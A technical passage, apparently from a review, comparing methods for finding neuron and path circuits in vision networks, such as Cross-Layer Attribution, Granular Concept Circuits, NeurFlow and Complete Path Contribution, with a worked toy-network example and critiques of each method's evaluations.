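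A forward trace starts from a neuron that is active on an image and follows its effects, but it may never reach the output. In the small network, setting $p$ to zero lowers $a$ by 1, $b$ by 1 and $c$ by 2, so under the Neuron Sensitivity Score of Kwon and colleagues, $c$ gets half of the total and $a$ and $b$ get a quarter each. Only $c$ meets a threshold of 0.3. But removing $c$ raises $t$, so the clipped score of $c$ is zero and the trace ends one layer short of the output. The edge from $p$ to $c$ is real, but the circuit does not show how $p$ helps to activate $t$.

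Kwon and colleagues trace forwards because tracing back from a class logit finds only what that class uses. For one photograph of a scoreboard, their method found 17 circuits, including ones for the background sky, flags and a clock. It also found a radiating pattern shared by daisies and peacocks, and a wheel concept shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans. However, a network can represent the sky without using it to recognise a scoreboard, so a forward circuit may have little effect on the prediction.

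*MINAR* (2026), a method for networks trained to carry out algorithms, ensures that every unit in its circuit connects to both the input and the output. It builds the circuit by taking the highest-scoring edge not yet included and adding a complete path from input to output through that edge.

### How many units to keep

Keeping a fixed number of neurons per layer makes the circuit's size predictable, but the number may be too large or too small for a given layer. If one predecessor scores 9 and the others score 0.1, keeping five includes four irrelevant neurons. If ten predecessors score 9, keeping five drops half of them. Rajaram and colleagues keep a fixed number per layer and call the rigid shape of their circuits the method's main limitation.

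With a threshold, the number of connections kept can vary. *ADAG* (2026), which traces neurons in language models, sets the threshold as a fraction of the target's value, so it scales with the activity being explained. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for image generators, compares the absolute value of each attribution with the threshold, so it also keeps strong inhibitory connections. This requires no extra computation, since the attribution already has a sign.

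### Skip connections

Layer-by-layer tracing assumes that a unit can affect the output only through the next layer. ResNet-50 breaks this assumption because its skip connections carry signals around the layers inside each block. The simplest fix is to treat each block as one step. Gradients and ablations work across a block, but raw weights don't, because no single weight matrix connects one block's output to the next block's output.

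The skip connection then becomes part of the edge. For example, it adds the value of channel 861 in one block to channel 861 in the next, so zeroing the first tends to lower the second even if the next block's own weights do nothing. This seems to be common in the ResNet-50 circuits that Kwon and colleagues drew, where channel 861 appears in four consecutive blocks and channels 618, 1374, 1617 and 1804 each appear in three. Some of these links may show only that the network passed a signal along, but a reader could easily mistake them for several stages of processing. Rajaram and colleagues avoid this confusion by drawing the residual links between equivalent channels in a separate colour.

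The problem is larger in a vision transformer, because the residual stream links each block to all later ones, but Kwon and colleagues record edges only between neighbouring blocks. If a neuron in the third block acts directly on one in the ninth, no edge represents that effect.

### Scoring against the next unit or the final target

The procedure above scores each unit by its effect on its immediate successor. The alternative scores every connection by its effect on the final target. The two methods give quite different results even in the small network. The table shows activation times gradient for the five edges between the inputs and the middle layer.

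| Edge | Effect on its successor | Effect on $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p \to a$ | +2 | +4 |
| $q \to a$ | −1 | −2 |
| $p \to b$ | +1 | +1 |
| $q \to b$ | +2 | +2 |
| $p \to c$ | +2 | −3 |

Measured by its effect on $c$, the edge from $p$ to $c$ is as strong as any other, but its effect on $t$ is strongly negative because $c$ inhibits $t$. The edge from $q$ to $a$ looks half as strong as the one from $q$ to $b$ in the first column and equally strong in the second. A local score does not measure how the successor affects later neurons. Liu and colleagues object more generally that scoring pairs first and combining them later misses how contributions interact along a whole path.

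Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, score against the final target. Their units are kernels, the grids of weights that join one channel to another, so each kernel is an edge in the circuit. For a target neuron $f$ and an image $x$, the score of a kernel $e$ is

$$S(e; f, x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|\,a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|,$$

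where $a_{h,w}$ is what the kernel adds to its channel at position $(h,w)$, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. The absolute value comes before the average, so helpful and harmful positions cannot cancel and inhibitory kernels count as much as excitatory ones. The method adds up the scores over all images, keeps the highest-scoring kernels and sets the rest to zero. There is no frontier. If a kernel can reach the target only through a weak connection, the gradient has to pass through that connection too and will be small.

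The researchers tested this on ImageNet-trained versions of AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, and on a second AlexNet that they had trained to use fewer connections. In each network they chose 60 channels from the third convolutional layer onwards. They computed scores on 2,000 images, then kept between 0.1 and 99 per cent of the kernels that could affect the channel. They measured success by the correlation between the channel's activations before and after pruning.

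In every network, choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than choosing them by the size of their weights. One gradient method removes kernels in stages and recalculates the scores each time, because a kernel's importance in the full network may differ from its importance in the circuit. This method did about as well as scoring the kernels once.

The researchers could prune some channels much further than others. One channel in AlexNet's third layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a circuit with only 13 of them produced activations that correlated highly with the channel's original ones. An image generated to activate this channel suggested that it detected something complicated, but the circuit mostly detected a magenta dot slightly to the right of centre. The reduction is large, though the channel is only three layers deep. Correlation is also a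 loose measure of agreement, since a circuit whose activations were all three times too large would still score perfectly.

The same method can separate the functions of a polysemantic neuron. One AlexNet channel responded to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues scored the kernels once on the terrier images and once on the cylinder images, which gave two subcircuits. As the researchers removed more kernels, each subcircuit stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two subcircuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers mixed the images and divided them at random, the resulting subcircuits behaved alike, so the separation came from scoring each category on its own images.

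A second channel responded to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew arcs of various sizes and rotations and pruned the network to preserve the response to a single arc. The subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that rotation, but not to arcs at other rotations. Right-angled corners inhibited the channel, and the researchers could also isolate subcircuits for this inhibition. The channel seems to be selective for circles partly because separate subcircuits inhibit it when corners are present, which a trace of only positive connections would have missed.

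When a researcher scores edges against the target, the highest-scoring ones may not connect to one another, so the circuit may include a kernel whose only strong route onwards was excluded. If the researcher scores neurons instead, contributions can also cancel, as they do for the input $q$.

### Cross-Layer Attribution

Rajaram and colleagues' method, Cross-Layer Attribution, selects neurons in each layer and revises its choices by passing over the layers in both directions. It first computes the average score $s_{m\to n}$ for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. In the first layer, it selects the $k$ neurons with the highest total score to all neurons in the second layer. In each later layer, it selects the $k$ neurons with the highest total score from the neurons already chosen in the previous layer.

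This first guess depends heavily on where the trace began, so the method then sweeps back through the layers, replacing the set of chosen neurons $C_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ with

$$C_\ell \leftarrow \operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{m}\ \sum_{n\in C_{\ell+1}} s_{m\to n}.$$

It then sweeps forwards, this time ranking neurons by what they receive from the chosen neurons in layer $\ell - 1$. The sweeps continue until the circuit stops changing. Like any local search, this can settle on a circuit that isn't the best available.

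Adding up the scores also favours neurons with many moderate connections. A neuron that scores 3 with each of five chosen neurons totals 15, so it ranks above one that scores 12 with a single chosen neuron, even if the lower-ranked neuron is that chosen neuron's main source of input.

The method found the known units of InceptionV1's car circuit, along with other neurons in layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d that all respond to cars. To test the circuit, Rajaram and colleagues replaced the activations along each of its paths with those from a picture of bananas and measured how much the model's predictions for sports cars changed. They changed more than with circuits chosen by weights, at random or by attribution to the car logits. The comparison with logit attribution favours scoring neurons against their neighbours, but it covers only one concept in one network. The test also disturbs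 paths between the chosen neurons, which probably favours a method that selects neurons for their connections to each other.

Their experiments with composite pictures show in more detail what a circuit does. The pictures combined ten ImageNet categories into 20 pairings, such as a tabby cat with pyjamas. When they disabled the sports-car circuit and showed the network pictures of a sports car with a loafer, it still recognized the loafer but not the car, and became about equally likely to choose any pairing that included a loafer. The circuits for whole pairings also overlapped heavily with the circuits for their two parts. The circuits for tabby with pyjamas and tabby with joystick shared five neurons across three layers, and all five responded to tabbies.

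The choice of $k$ has a limited effect on which neurons are selected. The researchers built circuits of increasing size, each from scratch, and compared each with the next. The neurons shared by the two circuits always made up at least 85 per cent of their union. If a circuit with 50 neurons per layer were entirely contained in one with 55, this figure would be 91 per cent.

The most practical result was making CLIP less easily misled by written words in images. Rajaram and colleagues collected photographs of red and green traffic lights and added text naming the wrong colour. CLIP classified 3 per cent of these correctly. Using only 50 images, they found the circuit of neurons that detects text. Removing it cut 6 per cent of the edges in one layer and raised accuracy to 87 per cent. That figure comes from a search over three layers and a range of circuit widths, so accuracy might be lower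 with settings chosen in advance. Even so, the large improvement is strong evidence that the circuit carried the influence of the text.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Rajaram and colleagues produce one circuit for a set of images, while Kwon and colleagues produce many circuits for a single image, one for each starting neuron. Choosing starting neurons from the top 10 per cent of activations instead of the top 1 per cent gives more circuits, but some of them are less related to the image.

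A neuron in the next layer joins a circuit if it passes two tests. The first is that its Neuron Sensitivity Score must be exceptionally high. To decide what counts as exceptional, Kwon and colleagues use Peak-over-Threshold, a method from the statistics of rare events such as floods. It begins with a provisional cut-off $u$, for example the 95th percentile of the scores, and fits a curve to the scores $S$ above it:

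$$P(S - u > x \mid S > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The parameter $\sigma$ determines how widely the high scores spread, and $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail decays. The fitted curve estimates how rare a score of any size is. The final threshold is set where scores become sufficiently rare, so it adapts to each neuron. In a layer of 512 channels, a provisional cut-off at the 95th percentile leaves about 26 scores for the fit, which is few for estimating the tail's shape.

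The second test is the Semantic Flow Score, which measures whether two neurons respond to the same images. If $T_m$ and $T_n$ are the sets of images that activate neurons $m$ and $n$ most, then

$$F_{m\to n} = \frac{|T_m \cap T_n|}{|T_m|}.$$

If the two neurons share 20 of their top 100 images, the score is 0.2. A neuron passes this test if its score is above the average for its layer. The neurons that pass both tests become the new frontier, and the trace continues until no neurons pass both.

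To check that the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues set the neurons in them to zero and measured the change in the logit, averaged over 100 random ImageNet images. They repeated this with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, and with an equal number from outside the circuits.

| Model | Unchanged | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
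| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

For three transformers, the researchers measured accuracy instead of logits, because these models rescale their activations internally, which can hide a change in the logits. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy from 76.6 to 58.5 per cent in ViT, from 81.9 to 36.9 per cent in Swin (a transformer that restricts attention to local windows), and from 62.2 to 23.8 per cent in CLIP. Random removal lowered average accuracy across the three models by less than one percentage point.

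The circuits clearly contain important neurons in all seven models, but random neurons are a weak baseline. The circuits start from some of the most active neurons in the network, while many random neurons are barely active on a given image, so setting them to zero changes little. A fairer comparison would use equally active neurons. Kwon and colleagues also take the small effect of removing neurons outside the circuits as evidence that the circuits are complete. But they removed only as many neurons as the circuits contain, so the many outside neurons that remained could still have been essential.

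They also lowered the provisional cut-off in ResNet-50 from the 95th percentile to the 60th. They describe the drop in the logit as largely consistent, although one of the looser settings left the logit at 10.42, compared with 6.41 at the 95th percentile. They recommend a cut-off between the 90th and 95th percentiles because looser ones added neurons without making the circuits more effective. However, a strict cut-off can split one concept across several circuits.

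The method can help investigate mistakes. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues switched off each circuit in the last block in turn, and then doubled each one's activations. Switching off a circuit associated with soccer balls increased the logit for schipperke, as did doubling the activations of one associated with the dog. This identifies which concepts were competing, but only for this image.

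### Keeping only positive connections

Because the Neuron Sensitivity Score sets negative values to zero, no inhibitory connection can enter these circuits. The effect builds up from layer to layer. Suppose we keep only the positive edges of the small network. The edge from $q$ to $a$ disappears, so $a$ rises from 1 to 2. Neuron $b$ stays at 3. The edge from $c$ to $t$ disappears as well, which leaves

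$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 \times 2 + 3) = 7.$$

The full network gives 2, and removing the inhibition from $c$ alone would give 5. The other 2 come from the layer below, where $a$ has lost its own inhibition and passes on a signal twice as large as it should be.

It would be a minor problem if the circuit only exaggerated the activation, because we could rescale it. But the function has changed too.

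| Inputs | Full network | Positive edges only |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0,\ q = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $p = 1,\ q = 0$ | 2 | 5 |
| $p = 0,\ q = 1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $p = 1,\ q = 1$ | 2 | 7 |

On these inputs, the full network detects whether at least one of $p$ and $q$ is present, and its output is the same for one or both. The circuit of positive edges instead adds the inputs with different weights, and no rescaling can turn that sum into the full network's function. In the full network, inhibition keeps the output from increasing when both inputs are present.

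Positive-only tracing can also miss excitation. A neuron that inhibits $c$ would raise $t$, but the trace would discard this route because both of its edges are negative.

An ablation test may not reveal any of this. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero in the full network reduces $t$ from 2 to 0, so the positive circuit passes the test. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that their circuits can reproduce the network's activations. A map of positive support helps show which concepts reinforce each other, but it doesn't explain why a neuron stays inactive when it should.

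### Features built from unlike parts

The Semantic Flow Score removes connections that make a circuit hard to read. But when a neuron depends strongly on a predecessor that looks unrelated, the network may be building something new.

A car detector like the one in InceptionV1 takes input from wheel and window detectors. The images that activate the wheel detector most might be close-ups of bicycle and tractor wheels, and the window detector's top images might be buildings, while the car detector's would be whole cars. The overlap could then be close to zero for both inputs, although the car detector depends on both. The more a feature's top images differ from those of its parts, the more likely the filter is to remove the connections that produce the feature.

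How often this happens depends on the size of the image sets. If each set holds a neuron's top 100 images out of 50,000, two unrelated neurons will share 0.2 images on average. The average overlap across a whole layer will often be low too, so a wheel detector might pass the filter with only a few cars among its top images. With shorter lists, even that small overlap could vanish. Kwon and colleagues recognise that an overly strict filter can remove valid connections, especially where neurons are polysemantic, and they chose the layer average as a compromise.

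The filter also affects what one can conclude from the finished circuits. Because it keeps only neurons with similar top images, the method would produce circuits that look like gradual refinement of a feature even if the network built most of its features by combining different ones. One ResNet-50 circuit, for example, goes from broad areas of blue to blue scales and then to blue decorations. A circuit in a transformer follows round shapes from balls and flowers to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. We can't tell from these examples whether refinement or combination is more common.

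The same applies to the user study. Over 90 per cent of its 33 participants found the connections appropriate, and 70 per cent preferred the circuits to those of an earlier method based on concept vectors. But the participants judged pictures of what each neuron responds to, after the filter had removed the pairs whose pictures didn't match.

### NeurFlow

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) traces backwards from a class logit and keeps both excitatory and inhibitory connections. For each target neuron, it selects the predecessors (normally 16) with the largest absolute scores, so a strongly inhibitory neuron is as likely to enter the circuit as an excitatory one. It then merges the selections for all targets in the layer and repeats the process.

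Cao and colleagues cut the images of a class into about 2,500 patches of different sizes and find the 50 that activate the target most. They define the best predecessors as the ones whose removal changes this list most. If only ten of the original 50 patches remain on the list, the loss is 0.2, and a lower loss means that the removed neurons were more important. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they rank the predecessors by integrated gradients on those 50 patches.

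The approximation works well for small sets. For single neurons in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the correlation between the score and the loss was above 0.6 in every layer tested. The correlation weakened as the sets grew to 50 neurons, as one would expect if neurons compensate for each other. Random sets of the same size rarely did better than the selected ones.

The advantage over raw weights was smaller. The average loss was lower by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet. With 50 patches, that is about four extra patches displaced in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet. For adjacent layers in GoogLeNet, weight size was nearly as good a guide to what defines a neuron's top patches.

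Cao and colleagues also ran the test that the previous two methods lack. They masked every neuron outside the circuit, from the classifier down to a given layer, and measured accuracy on 50 classes. With 16 predecessors per target, the networks kept much more of their accuracy than they did with the same number of random neurons. The results were less stable with four or eight predecessors. In a smaller test on ten classes, the loss of accuracy was negligible with 20 or 24. Masking the circuit instead had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy to almost zero in one late layer of GoogLeNet.

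These results also bear on whether to score against the next unit or the final target. Cao and colleagues compared the neurons their method found with those NeuronMCT selects by their effect on the output. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.72 in ResNet-50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet. A trace that starts at the logit and scores each neuron only against the next unit evidently finds most of the same neurons. The overlap is weaker evidence about the edges, where a local score can have the wrong sign for the target, as it does for the edge from $p$ to $c$.

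NeurFlow traces individual neurons first, then combines them into groups. It clusters each neuron's top patches by how similarly the network represents them, then groups neurons whose clusters match. A polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups, one for each of its meanings. To calculate the connection between two groups, NeurFlow scales each target neuron's scores so that their absolute values add up to 1, then sums the scores between the groups' members. Grouping makes the circuit much easier to read, but the sum can hide positive and negative connections that offset each other.

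The groups helped to explain why ResNet-50 wrongly labels some images as bees. Cao and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds in the network's last block. Most of the mislabelled images scored highly for petals and greenery. Masking those groups changed the predictions, while masking random neurons had almost no effect. Earlier work had suggested the connection with petals from image captions alone, which could show a correlation but not that the network relied on petals.

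NeurFlow does not fully solve the problem of joining pairs. It scores each connection on the patches that most activate its target, so the patches change at every step. The connection from a wheel detector to a car detector may be scored on patches showing whole cars, and the connection from a curve detector to the wheel detector on close-ups of tyres. Both connections can be correct without being strong on the same patch. The masking test can't detect this, because it removes neurons and leaves all the connections between the remaining ones in place.

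## Measuring whole paths from input to output

Multiplying edge scores, the obvious way to score a path, can give a wrong result even when each edge score is correct. The table compares these products with what each of the five paths to $t$ in the small network contributes, using activation times gradient for the edge scores.

| Path | Product of edge scores | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $p \to a \to t$ | $2 \times 2 = +4$ | +4 |
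| $q \to a \to t$ | $-1 \times 2 = -2$ | −2 |
| $p \to b \to t$ | $1 \times 3 = +3$ | +1 |
| $q \to b \to t$ | $2 \times 3 = +6$ | +2 |
| $p \to c \to t$ | $2 \times (-3) = -6$ | −3 |
| Sum | +5 | +2 |

A path's contribution here is the value of its input multiplied by the derivatives along the path, so $p \to a \to t$ gives $1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$. The contributions add up to 2, the activation of $t$. The products add up to 5 because each one also includes the activation of the middle neuron. The activation of $a$ is 1, so including it changes nothing, but the path through $c$ is doubled and both paths through $b$ are tripled. This makes the path from $q$ through $b$ look stronger than the one from $p$ through $a$, although it is half as strong.

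Multiplying derivatives instead of scores solves the problem for a single image, but averaging over images can still create false paths like the one from headlights to cats. If the path's first edge has a derivative of 1 on car images and 0 on cat images, and its second edge has the reverse, the product is zero on every image. But over equal numbers of car and cat images, each derivative averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25. Avoiding this error requires multiplying the derivatives along the path for each image before averaging over images.

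The two paths from $q$ cancel, so a method that gives each input a single score would leave $q$ out of the circuit. However, cutting the edge from $q$ to $a$ would double $t$.

### Dividing the output among paths

Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, extends this calculation to networks whose derivatives change with the input. It starts from integrated gradients. As the input moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual image $x$, the change in an output $y$ is

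$$\Delta y = \sum_{i_0} (x_{i_0}-x'_{i_0})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,d\alpha,$$

where $i_0$ runs over the input values and $\alpha$ is the position on the line. By the chain rule, the derivative inside the integral is a sum over every chain of neurons from that input to the output, and each term is the product of the derivatives along one chain. Moving the sum outside the integral leaves one term per path:

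$$C_{i_0,i_1,\dots,i_L} = (x_{i_0}-x'_{i_0})\int_0^1 \prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\partial A^l_{i_l}}{\partial A^{l-1}_{i_{l-1}}}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $i_l$ is the path's neuron in layer $l$, and layer $L$ is the output. Because the product is inside the integral, a path gets credit only at points on the line where all its edges transmit a signal at once. The contributions of all paths add up to $\Delta y$, even after averaging over images. Halving the weights into a neuron and doubling the weights out of it doesn't change these contributions, although it did change a raw-weight ranking.

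Summing the contributions of groups of paths gives the contributions of larger parts of the network. The sum over all paths from one pixel is that pixel's integrated gradient. The two paths through $a$ add up to +2, the two through $b$ to +3 and the one through $c$ to −3, matching those neurons' integrated-gradients scores. A circuit's contribution is the sum over all paths that stay inside it. Setting the gradient to zero outside the circuit during the backward pass gives this sum without listing the paths. If each of the network's paths belongs to exactly one of several circuits, the circuits' contributions add up to $\Delta y$. Liu and colleagues call this hierarchical completeness.

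Completeness doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful, because a circuit's contribution describes its part in the intact network, which can differ from what the circuit would do alone. In the small network, the paths through $a$ and $c$ contribute $2 - 3 = -1$. But if we run the network with only $a$ and $c$, $t$ is 0, since a ReLU can't go below zero.

The choice of baseline determines which change the paths explain. If the baseline is $p = 1$, $q = 0$ instead of zero for both, $t$ is 2 at both ends of the line. The three paths from $p$ then contribute nothing, while those from $q$ still contribute −2 and +2. Both sets of contributions are valid, each for the change from its own baseline.

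### Influence paths

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for a single path is mathematically equivalent to the influence paths that Lu, Mardziel and colleagues defined in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). That paper already required the influences of all paths to add up to the influence of the input, and it used the chain rule to divide the input's influence among them.

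The model was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The researchers asked how the subject's grammatical number (as in "boys") affects the choice of verb ("run" or "runs"). As a baseline, they replaced the subject with a vector halfway between its singular and plural forms, so the paths reflected only the effect of number. The paths connected the LSTM's gates, which are groups of neurons, rather than single neurons.

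The same route was the strongest in every type of sentence tested. In the simplest sentences, which had only 16 paths, it accounted for 47 per cent of the positive contribution for singular subjects and 33 per cent for plural ones. In the longest sentences, with 41,561 paths, its share fell to 7 and 3 per cent. The number of a noun between the subject and the verb travelled along an equivalent route, which pushed the model towards the wrong verb whenever the two nouns differed in number.

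The researchers then replaced the gates outside the subject's main path with their average values. Accuracy on the two longer sentence types was about 70 per cent, compared with 87 and 96 per cent for the full model and 50 per cent for guessing. Averaging out only the intervening noun's path raised the full model's accuracy to 93 and 99 per cent. The main path was evidently important and the intervening noun's path harmful, but much of the model's ability depended on gates outside the main path.

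If the contributions of individual paths add up to the total, one line of algebra shows that the contributions of groups of paths do too. Liu and colleagues add more by measuring how much the paths cancel each other out and by finding the strongest paths in a network with far too many to list.

### Searching for the strongest paths

A classifier with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.6 billion paths to each logit. If the derivatives are fixed, finding the strongest path is a standard route-planning problem. The search only needs to record the strongest continuation from each neuron to the output, because that continuation is the same however the path reached the neuron.

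*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules. It scored paths by LRP and ranked them by absolute value, since two negative factors can make a large positive product. To find the second-strongest path, its algorithm groups the remaining paths by the layer at which they first depart from the strongest one, then searches each group. The result is exact for paths between single neurons and approximate when each unit contains several neurons. Xiong and colleagues had thus already solved the problem for any number of paths when there is no integral, although Liu and colleagues know of only one earlier exact search, which finds just the single best path.

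With integration, the search can no longer rely on recording a single best continuation at each neuron. Suppose two unfinished paths meet at the same neuron, and the integral has two steps. The first path has accumulated values of 3 and 1 at the two steps, and the second has 1 and 3. One continuation multiplies these values by 2 and 0, and the other by 0 and 4. Summed over the two steps, the first path scores higher with the first continuation (6 against 4), but the second path scores higher with the second (12 against 2). In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this rules out the usual efficient method, and used a greedy search that isn't guaranteed to find the best path.

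Liu and colleagues use a best-first search instead:

1. For every neuron and integration step, calculate the largest product of derivatives, ignoring signs, that any continuation to the output can reach.
2. Put the beginnings of paths (prefixes) in a queue, starting with one for each input, and order them by an upper bound on the strongest path that could grow from each.
3. Take out the entry with the highest value. If it is a prefix, extend it by one neuron in every possible way and return the results to the queue. Prefixes go back with a new bound, finished paths with their exact strength.
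4. If the entry is a finished path, report it. Stop after reporting $k$ paths.

For a prefix that ends at neuron $i$ of layer $l$ and has accumulated the value $v_s$ at step $s$, the bound is

$$|C| \le \sum_s |v_s|\,R^l_i(s),\qquad R^l_i(s) = \max_j\left|\frac{\partial A^{l+1}_j}{\partial A^l_i}(s)\right| R^{l+1}_j(s),$$

with $R = 1$ at the output. Extending a prefix can lower its bound but never raise it. When a finished path reaches the front of the queue, nothing still in the queue can grow into a stronger one, so the search can safely report it. The paths come out in order of strength, and one can stop at any time with a correct list so far.

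In the small network, the queue starts with $p$ (bound 4) and $q$ (bound 2). Extending $p$ gives prefixes through $a$, $b$ and $c$ with bounds of 4, 1 and 3. The search completes the prefix through $a$ and reports +4, then completes the one through $c$ and reports −3. If we want only two paths, it stops there without extending $q$.

The bounds are exact in this case because the derivatives are constant. In the two-step example, the first path has a bound of $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 4 = 10$, but its best continuation gives only 6. Loose bounds make the search explore prefixes that don't lead to top-scoring paths, and in the worst case the search could take exponentially long.

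The search was fast on the networks Liu and colleagues tried, which were fully connected networks (MLPs) trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The largest had 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, which makes about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ paths, and the search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. Memory was a tighter limit. This run needed 80 GB, but the laptop had only 36 GB, so it had to compress data and move it to disk. For the language model GPT-2 small, the derivatives between just one pair of layers would take up 2.5 TB.

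Liu and colleagues also tested whether tracing layer by layer finds the same paths. In the three-layer network, they kept the most important neurons in each layer and listed the paths between them. To include all of the strongest paths, they had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted. Keeping the most important edges instead still required about 100 times as many. A trace that keeps only a few neurons per layer is therefore likely to miss some of the strongest paths, at least in a small digit classifier.

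### A silent neuron

In the same digit classifier, neuron 13 in the first hidden layer is active on images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the logit for 3. Its effects on later neurons might all be weak, or they might be strong and cancel each other out.

This neuron has $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ paths through the next two layers to the logit. Liu and colleagues added up the paths' positive and negative contributions separately and found that the two totals were nearly equal in size and about as large as on images where the neuron had a strong net effect. In the second hidden layer, some neurons had almost no net effect because strong paths through them cancelled, and others because they had only weak paths.

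The researchers picked this neuron because its activation and its contribution were poorly correlated, so it may have been atypical. To check, they measured all 128 neurons in the layer for every combination of image class and logit. In each case, they divided the gross contribution (the sum of the absolute values of the positive and negative parts) by the size of the net contribution. This ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for edges into the next layer, and the result was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random starting points.

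Some of that increase is unavoidable, since dividing a sum into smaller pieces cannot reduce the gross total. In the small network, the gross total is 2 for the inputs, 8 for the middle neurons and 12 for the paths, while the net total is 2 in each case. The increase was large enough to show that edge scores hid most of the opposing effects in this network.

Replacing the black baseline image with grey, white or the average digit changed the neuron's net contribution but left the positive and negative totals much the same. The lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80 per cent. On a few images, however, nearly every path changed sign. The neuron was only weakly active on these images. Its activation lay between its values on the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other baseline to the image.

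### Path contributions and interventions

A path's gradient-based contribution can differ from the effect of intervening on that path. In path patching, a researcher replaces the value along one path with its value from another input, while all other paths keep their original values. Liu and colleagues compare the two methods on a network that computes $u + v - uv$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and four paths lead to it: a direct path from each input, and a path from each input through the product. Patching each path separately with the value 0 gives an effect of +1 for each direct path and −1 for each path through the product, which add up to 0. The gradient-based contributions are +1 for each direct path and −0.5 for each path through the product, which add up to 1.

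The difference comes from the product. Patching either of its two paths removes the whole product, so patching them separately counts it twice. If one path is already patched, patching the other has no effect. The contribution of −0.5 is the average of these two cases. It equals the Shapley value in this network, but the two aren't always equal.

In the digit classifier, the researchers patched each of neuron 13's 100 strongest paths in about 3,000 settings, with different random sets of other neurons held at their baseline values. Each path's effect varied across settings, but its contribution was close to its effect in the otherwise intact network. Patching all the positive or all the negative paths at once also changed the output by about as much as their contributions predicted. This is good evidence that the contributions are causal, though the test covered only one neuron in one small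 network.

### Head pairs in a vision transformer

The analysis is much coarser for ViT-B/16, the only ImageNet model in the study. Liu and colleagues chose two of the model's 12 blocks at a time and grouped all paths by how they crossed each block, either through one of its 12 attention heads or past them in the residual stream. This gives $13 \times 13 = 169$ groups, each of which combines every route through the rest of the network. They used 50 validation images from each of four classes (pill bottle, mailbag, tape player and convertible), with the average ImageNet image as the baseline and 512 integration steps.

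At blocks 1 and 5, paths through a head in both blocks had a small net contribution in all four classes, because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. The pattern varied between images in strength and sometimes in sign. For pill bottles, the researchers also compared different pairs of blocks and found that paths through the heads of block 5 carried a large share of the output, whereas nearly all of the output bypassed the heads of both block 1 and block 10.

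These results show that the formula works on a model of this size and that heads in different blocks can have opposing effects. Liu and colleagues did not trace paths between single neurons in ViT-B/16 or search it for the strongest paths, and they did not study any convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also do not interpret the head patterns. It is still unknown whether cancellation between neuron-level paths is as common in large image classifiers as in the digit networks.

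### Cell types in a model of the retina

A small convolutional network has few enough paths between channels that every one can be examined. Liu and colleagues fitted a three-layer model to recordings from 36 ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain, in a mouse retina exposed to films of natural scenes. Each of the two hidden layers has 16 channels, which stand for cell types, so $16 \times 16 = 256$ channel paths lead to each ganglion cell.

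The gross contribution was 6.2 times the net for the median cell, and the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 12.8 across all 36 cells. Inhibition made up 45 per cent of the gross total. In the cell that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory paths and became active when excitation peaked. The researchers suggest that inhibition sharpens the cell's response instead of suppressing it constantly. Measuring each layer's contributions separately could not have shown which first-layer channels converged on which second-layer channels.

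Paths that rose and fell together also formed larger patterns, four of which accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the median cell. The dominant pattern was more similar between cells of the same type (those that respond when light increases, or those that respond when it decreases) than between cells of different types.

The results were stable when the researchers changed the baseline from the average image of the film to uniform grey. The rankings of the 256 paths under the two baselines correlated at 0.96, although the typical ratio of gross to net contribution rose from 6.2 to 8.2. A second model trained from another random start gave nearly the same decomposition. It is less certain that the paths exist in the mouse, because the median cell's predicted responses correlated at only 0.42 with its recorded ones.

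### Influential neuron paths in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did work with single neurons in ImageNet transformers. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, they look for one influential neuron in each MLP block. Their Joint Attribution Score increases the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual activations $\bar w_n$ and measures how the probability $F$ of the correct class responds:

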